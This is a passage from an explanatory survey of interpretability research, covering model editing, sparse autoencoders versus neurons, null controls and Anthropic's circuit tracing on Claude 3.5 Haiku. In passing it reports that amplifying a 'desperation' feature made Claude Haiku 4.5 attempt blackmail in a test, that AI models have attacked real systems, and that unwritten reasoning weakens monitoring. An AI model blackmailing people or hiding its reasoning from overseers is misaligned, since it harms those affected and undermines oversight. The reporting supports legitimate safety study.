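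For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method in which the researchers specified the weights to change scored 0.915. The existing method suppressed the addresses in ordinary answers almost as well as the simple one. But after the researchers trained the models further on other people's details, the model edited in the right place leaked the fewest addresses. For numerical details, the best existing method did equally well after this training.

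This is the clearest evidence that knowing a fact's location can make a change to it more durable. But the evidence comes from facts that the researchers had confined to known weights, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may spread a memory much more widely.

### Editing under realistic use

Most early studies measured success in ways that overstated how well the methods worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tried to correct a model's wrong answers with six methods. The average success rate was 38.5%, while earlier evaluations had reported about 96%.

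Two features of the usual tests caused most of the difference. One is teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens while the model answers. If the new answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first name wrong, the test still feeds it "Horacio" and then gives it credit for "Coppola". The other is that the tests cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides any later errors. One edited model correctly said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, and then added "on April 2nd". With ROME on Llama-3-8B, 95.4% of answers were right when the team cut them off, but only 47.8% when it let the model finish.

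Repeated edits do much more damage. After 1,000 successive edits, ROME's success rate on the edited questions was 0.1% in all three models tested, while a form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5%. New edits overwrote earlier ones and disrupted unrelated knowledge.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used a simpler test, negation. After editing a model to say that the actor Danielle Darrieux's native language was English instead of French, they asked it to continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited model should no longer say "English". On a standard dataset, nine editing methods got Llama-3-8B to give the new answer to 96% to 98% of ordinary prompts, but it also gave that answer to 67% to 77% of negated ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits only link a name to a word.

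The failure was less severe on one of the four datasets, where the figure for negated prompts was only 4% to 8%. Some of the failure may also reflect a general weakness with negation, but that would not explain the results of the second test, in which a model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several layers, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer 93.4% of the time on the standard dataset but called the new statement true only 37.3% of the time.

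### Do the consequences change too?

If someone becomes a citizen of Japan, the head of state of that person's country also changes. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first systematic test of them, a benchmark called RippleEdits. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 31.9% of the benchmark's questions about consequences, the answer already appears word for word in the edited fact, so a model can answer them correctly by copying.

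In *SUIT* (2025), the best of three methods correctly answered about half the questions that required using the new answer to find another fact, as with the head of state. It got 26% of logical consequences right. All three methods scored zero when the question identified the edited person through someone else, for example by asking about the citizenship of "Ben's sister" after an edit that named only Anna.

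Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked for the cause of such failures. The models recalled a fine-tuned fact 97% to 100% of the time and could usually recall the second fact too, but they could rarely combine the two without writing out their reasoning. Shi found that the second step begins to use the intermediate answer, here "Japan", in the middle layers. Fine-tuning had trained the model to output "Japan", but its activations in those layers still mostly resembled those for the old country.

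Shi confirmed by patching that the second step was working but receiving the wrong input. Putting the original model's activation for "Japan" into a middle layer at the right position raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from between 21% and 28% to about 55%.

Shi then added a penalty to the training. It pulls the activation at the end of "the country of citizenship of" plus the person's name towards the one the original model has when it reads "This is about Japan". These are the results on two-step questions whose final answer is never the edited word itself:

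| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with its own facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New fact, fine-tuning plus reasoning exercises | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| New fact, with Shi's penalty | 71% | 62% | 63% |

In this case, knowing the location did help to change the fact. Shi had found where the next step reads the fact, which matters more for changing it than where restoring an activation most affects the answer.

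### Does a successful repair show understanding?

A powerful enough tool can change a model successfully without a correct account of the mechanism. Lazebnik judged whether biologists understood a radio by whether they could fix it. By that standard, Meng's team understood how GPT-2 XL stores a fact, because they could replace it. But their editing method, ROME, also works in layers where tracing finds little, and Wang and Veitch could make a model more truthful through attention heads chosen at random.

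Medicine has many treatments that worked before anyone could explain them. Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) note in *The Case for Model Science* that people used aspirin for more than seven decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In 1971, researchers found that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins. This explained both why it relieves pain and why it harms the stomach, since prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. Without a similar explanation, a developer who knows only that an edit changes a model's answer cannot foresee that the model will also complete "is not" with the new answer.

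A failed repair is just as hard to interpret. Biecek and colleagues point out that understanding a disease does not necessarily provide a treatment. Scientists traced sickle-cell disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, but they lacked a tool to correct it, and regulators did not approve a treatment that edits patients' genes until 2023. Some failed edits to models are similar. ROME's collapse after 1,000 edits may be better evidence of accumulated damage to the weights than of a mistake by Meng's team about where a single fact is.

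Edits are better evidence for a proposed mechanism when researchers use it to predict which edits will fail. Shi kept the layer, the penalty and the training text the same and changed only the target, replacing the activation for the new answer with one for an unrelated person or place. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell to between 15% and 23%, though it should have stayed about the same if any strong push at that layer were enough.

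## Neurons or learned features: choosing the unit to study

Before researchers can ablate, patch or edit the parts of a network, they have to decide what the parts are. Biologists can often start from the cell, but researchers who study language models have no agreed unit. They began with single neurons, and around 2023 many switched to features that a second network learns from the activations. In 2026 several teams argued for going back to neurons.

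### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds to cats' faces and also to the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one activates, a researcher can't tell which of these things the network has detected, and ablating it may affect several unrelated behaviours.

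Attempts to describe neurons systematically also went badly. Cammarata describes two from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

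The leading explanation was superposition, mentioned above as a possible source of scaling laws. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by using a different direction in the activations for each feature and allowing the directions to overlap.

Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two numbers. It can use directions 120° apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero.

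| Features present | Stored numbers | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can read one feature perfectly, but two at once each appear at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together. If each one is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. The vectors in a language model have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that overlap only slightly.

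If the two stored numbers are the activations of two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic. For example, the first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C. A researcher who looked at the three directions instead would find one feature in each.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere, but they aren't aligned with the neurons. For example, if a network stores two features as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features.

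### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This second network converts an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from the list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

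ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights in *W*₁, *b*₁, *W*₂ and *b*₂, and each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature. A standard loss is

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, so it is zero for a perfect reconstruction. The second adds up all the feature activations and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The researchers also keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could make the second term tiny by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

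With the three directions above, the feature activations (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both rebuild *x* = (1, 0) exactly. When λ is 0.1, the first list has a loss of 0.1 and the second 0.25, so training favours the list that uses one feature. The second term of the loss also makes the autoencoder tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. For example, the list (0.95, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.0975, slightly below that of the exact answer.

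After training, researchers or another language model label each feature by reading the text that activates it most. Researchers can then steer the original model by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream or suppressing it. But neither term in the loss measures whether a feature makes sense to a person or whether the original model uses it.

### The case against learned features

One way to check an autoencoder is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) used scaling laws to convert this decline into training compute. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit of features requires autoencoders at several layers, which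 could make the predictions even worse.

In the discussion that followed, the researcher Leo Gao broadly agreed but wanted to add a second standard, how fully people can explain when a feature activates. Neel Nanda, whose work on modular addition appears above, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate autoencoders and guessed that they could be useful despite their errors.

Tests of whether sparse autoencoders are useful were discouraging. An elaborate method for steering a model should at least compete with simple ones, such as asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions this result alongside the complaint that training them is more art than science. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results from applying them to practical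 tasks.

That December, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues on the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had largely moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now start from problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and that suit their skills, and they measure progress by experiment.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year from trying to decompose models fully towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to know why.

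A practical test guards against explanations that merely look convincing, but it doesn't settle whether features are the parts a model uses. The editing experiments showed that people can change a model successfully without locating the parts responsible. A method can also identify a real part of a mechanism and still perform worse than a well-written prompt.

### Which features change the answer

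Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to investigate worrying behaviour. The June issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for this, but describes two problems. The autoencoders produce a separate list of features for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations, and many of those features concern syntax or particular words.

One of its experiments averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. When an assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary features mostly concerned numbers, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the turn-averaged features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten from those features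 only 74% of the time, compared with 95% from the ordinary features, which often include exact phrases.

Labels based on the text that activates a feature can also mislead people about what the feature does. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* gives an example with two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both activate on the word "green" and directly raise the probability of green-related words. When the prompt asks for the colour of grass, suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other has no effect.

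The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one connects to. The ineffective feature connects to features for web colour codes, so they expected it to matter when the model was asked for one. When they asked for the code for green and suppressed the feature, the model gave the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with one effective feature in each, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the effective feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

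| Information given about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| That text and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard information, Opus did little better than guessing. The connections helped, but there were only ten groups, and the team calls the result preliminary. The same method picked out one feature related to desperation. Amplifying it made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while amplifying the other candidates, which seemed to concern only talk about desperation, did not.

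These results support intervening on learned features. They are also evidence against treating a feature's label as an explanation, because two features with nearly the same label can have different effects.

### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found apparent task-related activity in the fish's brain.

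The error was statistical. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the software tests each one for activity. If 50,000 volumes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking active because of noise, about 50 will. One correction makes a false alarm anywhere in the brain unlikely by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Here that gives a threshold of 0.000001.

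*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness. It cites a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The transformers had learned nothing, but the autoencoders still found features that seemed interpretable.

Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to the language model BERT with random weights, and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some patterns passed the 0.05 significance threshold. The usual correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove these, but a probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not seen, more accurately than one would expect from an untrained network.

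A random network still gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different vectors, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. Similarly, an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" because the word always enters the network as the same vector. The comparison with the salmon is therefore imperfect, since the fish had no information about emotions while the random network does have information about words. Such a feature is real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned it or uses it.

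### What a null control would look like

A null control runs the whole method where there is nothing of the relevant kind to find. For a sparse autoencoder, it might go like this, with invented numbers:

1. Train the autoencoder on a language model's activations, label 1,000 features and test whether each label predicts when the feature activates on new text. Suppose 70% pass.
2. Build 19 networks with the same architecture but random weights. Repeat everything on each one, using the same text, autoencoder settings, labelling program and pass mark. Suppose they score between 58% and 66%, with an average of 62%.
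3. Calculate *p* = (1 + *k*)/(1 + 19), where *k* is the number of random networks that score at least 70%. Here *k* is 0, so *p* is 0.05.
4. Report the gap of 8 percentage points as well as the 70%.

The trained model scores higher than every random one, so training made some difference. But a reader who saw only the 70% would greatly overestimate that difference.

The next step is to test a rival hypothesis, for example that the features only show which word the model is reading. Researchers could keep the trained word vectors and randomise all the later layers. If 69% of features still pass, the score is little evidence about what the later layers compute. Other controls randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations or use a half-trained copy of the model, and each tests a different rival hypothesis. When Méloux and colleagues applied a control of this kind to probes, some findings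 disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

They call this a low bar, and want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. For GPT-2's name circuit, they could ask how the logit difference changes when they ablate a given head, and accept any subset of heads as an explanation. They would then repeat the search on many random samples of sentences. A head that appears in 98 of 100 searches deserves more confidence than one that appears in 40, but a single published list of heads doesn't show this difference.

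More data won't help when several circuits fit equally well, as in the small networks discussed earlier. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper problem and recommend more targeted interventions to tell the circuits apart.

### Goodfire's return to neurons

If learned features have these problems, researchers might do better to study the network's own neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition.

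One piece of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there until later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

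Another was InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neuron made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools for viewing neurons. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Changing the suspected cause gives stronger evidence than reinterpreting an old circuit. If the network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, the improved version should have mixed them too. Smaller versions did not combine unrelated things either, but had broader neurons, such as one for all cars. The result may not carry over to language models, which have to represent a much wider range of things.

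For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The audits estimated that about 90% of these positive and negative sides have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

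Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations. The idea of related offshoots makes it harder to decide what counts as one job, because people are good at finding connections. For example, they could link a cat's face to the front of a car because both have two bright round shapes side by side. A null control for such ratings would mix examples from two randomly chosen neurons and check how often raters still report a single job.

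### What the tests on Qwen3.6 measured

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, called experts. For every token, the team ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

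The ablated neurons differ from token to token, so this does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. The 2.9% is not negligible either, since on a loss of 2 it would be 0.058, over twice the difference that the scaling law predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. Sparsity also does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, because a model could use very few neurons on each token even if every one of them responded to a dozen unrelated things.

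The team therefore also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because a description such as "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from nearly everything else. The test does not show whether the neuron also fires for Utah.

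Accuracy in such a test is also a poor guide to how often a prediction of firing would be right in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that make it fire and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, but also 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would actually make the neuron fire.

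In one of two more demanding tests, a model used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Both results show that the descriptions capture much of what happens when a neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

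Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models are easier to understand than people thought. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors of the safety of OpenAI's models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, which Anthropic has backed.

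### Checks by other researchers

The sparsity result came from one model. A pseudonymous team, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, and asked how many of the strongest neurons each one has to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

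| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The team also noticed that Goodfire's test had left untouched one expert that processes every token. If that expert is counted, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. The model is still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

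The study did not test whether the neurons have clear meanings, so it does not contradict Cammarata's 90% figure. It does show how long a complete explanation could get. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, explaining one token from the largest Gemma model might require combining 286,000 of these descriptions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found more support for studying neurons by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

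Shone and Dunlap (2026) apply the pragmatic test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Steering models using neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons need no extra training, so they are a sensible first choice for steering. For detecting harmful text, a trained classifier is probably the better choice if labelled examples are available.

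Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, the right unit could be neurons for studying what a layer computes and learned directions for studying the information that passes between layers. This would fit the view of Williams and colleagues that a network has no single correct division into parts.

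Goodfire's results mostly concern strong activations on ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that much of the original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally serves a different function related to tornadoes. If dangerous behaviour depended on a function that rare, a description could omit it and still pass the test against random text.

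## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers

Once researchers have the right units, they still have to find out how those units work together. Anthropic's interpretability team published two papers on this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for mapping how learned features influence one another. In the second paper, Lindsey and colleagues apply this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose way of adding two numbers is described above. They study about ten kinds of behaviour, from suggesting a diagnosis to refusing a harmful request. Few commercial models have been publicly examined in such detail.

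### Features that stand in for neurons

The features of a sparse autoencoder show what a network represents at one point but not how it got there. A transcoder instead takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, which means its features can replace the neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's neurons and of all later ones. For layer *k*, with residual stream *x*ₖ, the feature activations *a*ₖ and the predicted output *ŷ*ₖ are

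*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ*x*ₖ)

*ŷ*ₖ = *D*₁ₖ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₖ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₖₖ*a*ₖ

JumpReLU replaces values below a threshold with zero. Training adjusts the weights in *E* and *D* to bring the predictions close to the neurons' real outputs, and a penalty keeps most features inactive.

The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Its predictions have a normalised error of 21.7%, and errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons of a smaller research model with a transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts.

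They therefore build a corrected replacement for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Replace the neurons with features, and add an error term at every layer and token for whatever the features missed.
3. Fix the attention weights at the values the original model used, along with the divisors that rescale the residual stream.

On this one prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original. It is also simple enough to divide the input to any feature into separate contributions, each equal to the activation of an earlier feature multiplied by a weight. Here is an example for a feature that makes the model say "Austin", with invented numbers:

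| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error term | | | 0.4 |

The "Texas" feature supplies half of the total of 4.0, and the "Dallas" feature supplies 10% directly. If "Dallas" also supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", it contributes another 30% of the total through "Texas", or 40% altogether.

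An attribution graph shows all these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the answer. A program removes the nodes with the least total influence on the answer, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, because none of the automatic grouping methods they tried worked well enough.

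### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. One has two steps, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The other is a memorised association, which appears as direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

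The researchers chose their groups of features before testing them in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for saying a capital, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route. If the California features had only made words about California more likely, the model might well have answered "California". Instead, later parts of the network found the capital of whichever state the researchers supplied. The experiment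 doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the shortcut.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The team also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, the line break before the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

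Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". The researchers also suppressed the features for both words and activated one for "green", at each token of the prompt in turn. This affected the last word of the model's line only when done at the line break.

The chosen word also affects the words before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the features for a new word made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time, and Haiku often changed the rest of the line to fit. For example, after a first line about moonlight, activating "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

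The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it studied. Either the transcoder has no features for the other words or Haiku doesn't always choose its rhymes early. So the experiments show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

### Interventions that can't fail

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The two models could give the same answer for different reasons, so researchers have to test the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. Even then, some interventions would seem to confirm the graph however Haiku reached its answer.

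To change a feature, the researchers choose a range of layers and write the change directly into the residual stream, without letting the neurons in those layers react. In the table above, setting the "Texas" feature to zero removes 2.0 from the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" reads the residual stream within the chosen range, simple arithmetic guarantees that its input falls by the predicted 2.0, so we learn nothing about the model from the drop.

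Effects on later layers are a real test of the graph, because the model itself computes them. A predicted effect may not appear because parts missing from the graph overwhelm it, or because an indirect route in the graph doesn't exist in the model, which the team calls mechanistic unfaithfulness. The team puts most trust in changes to the model's answer, such as a switch to "Sacramento". However, it usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the results are better evidence that an influence exists than of how strong it is.

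Ameisen and colleagues also checked the predictions more systematically. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of ablating the first feature in the model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original had moved in similar directions, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Cross-layer features can make a transcoder unfaithful to the model by skipping steps. Suppose one layer of a model turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark", and a later layer turns "Denmark" into "Danish". A cross-layer feature for Copenhagen can write both "Denmark" and "Danish". The transcoder's output is correct, but its graph has no step from Denmark to Danish. A researcher would then expect removing "Denmark" to leave "Danish" in place, but the model would lose both.

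*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this error in a small logical network whose real circuit was known. The penalty on active features can encourage the error, since one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders with and without cross-layer connections sometimes yield very different circuits for the same behaviour. Because the error shortens routes, it is unlikely to have created the Texas step in Haiku, but it could have produced the direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

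### When the graph misses the main step

The published studies come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues call these studies existence proofs and say that their tools biased which cases they selected.

The method's most serious gap is that it does not explain attention. It fixes the attention weights, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. The graph leaves out the induction heads, which earlier methods had already revealed, so in this case the new method explains less than those methods did.

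The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to features that respond to option B but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to look for that separately, and found three features that respond to correct options.

The graphs also show only active features. Sometimes a model gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another, and the suppressed feature won't appear in the graph unless a researcher already suspects it matters and adds it.

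### A test on a mechanism already known

Anthropic released free software for making attribution graphs in 2025. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes using the software to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Researchers at EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions. According to a joint report by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings and generally produced sensible graphs. The small models' mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's, and error terms sometimes hid the important part.

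Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a more demanding check. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and looked for the same mechanism.

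It found many features that favour larger numbers, without the long series of experiments that the 2023 study needed. But these features were less tidy than the neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer 18 strongly favoured years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the answer only if the starting year was 11. A third, which ranked 14th of 137 in influence, favoured small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active in the middle of phrases such as "pros and cons".

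Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and measured each one's effect on the answer separately. Either choice could have made the result look messier. The 2023 account is also an imperfect standard for comparison, because researchers had worked it out from a trained network. Still, someone with only the transcoder would have found relevant parts but might not have arrived at the simple description based on the neurons.

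Other researchers have extended the method to new kinds of model and have automated parts of it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that reads images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, the replacement model keeps 82% to 89% of the original protein model's performance. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training the transcoders, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features with less human work.

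### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Only Anthropic can repeat the rhyme experiment on Haiku, because the weights are private. Other researchers can test whether open models do the same thing, but first they need to define planning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must cause it to write a context in which the word fits. For example, a model that is going to say "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is" needs to write "an" first.

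They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest usually chose "an" when it should, and ablating its features for the planned word made it do so less often. In models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, multiplying the activations of these features by five corrected many of the errors. All this planning was only a word or two ahead. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned the line around it as Haiku had. (Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped to develop circuit tracing, so this isn't a fully independent replication.)

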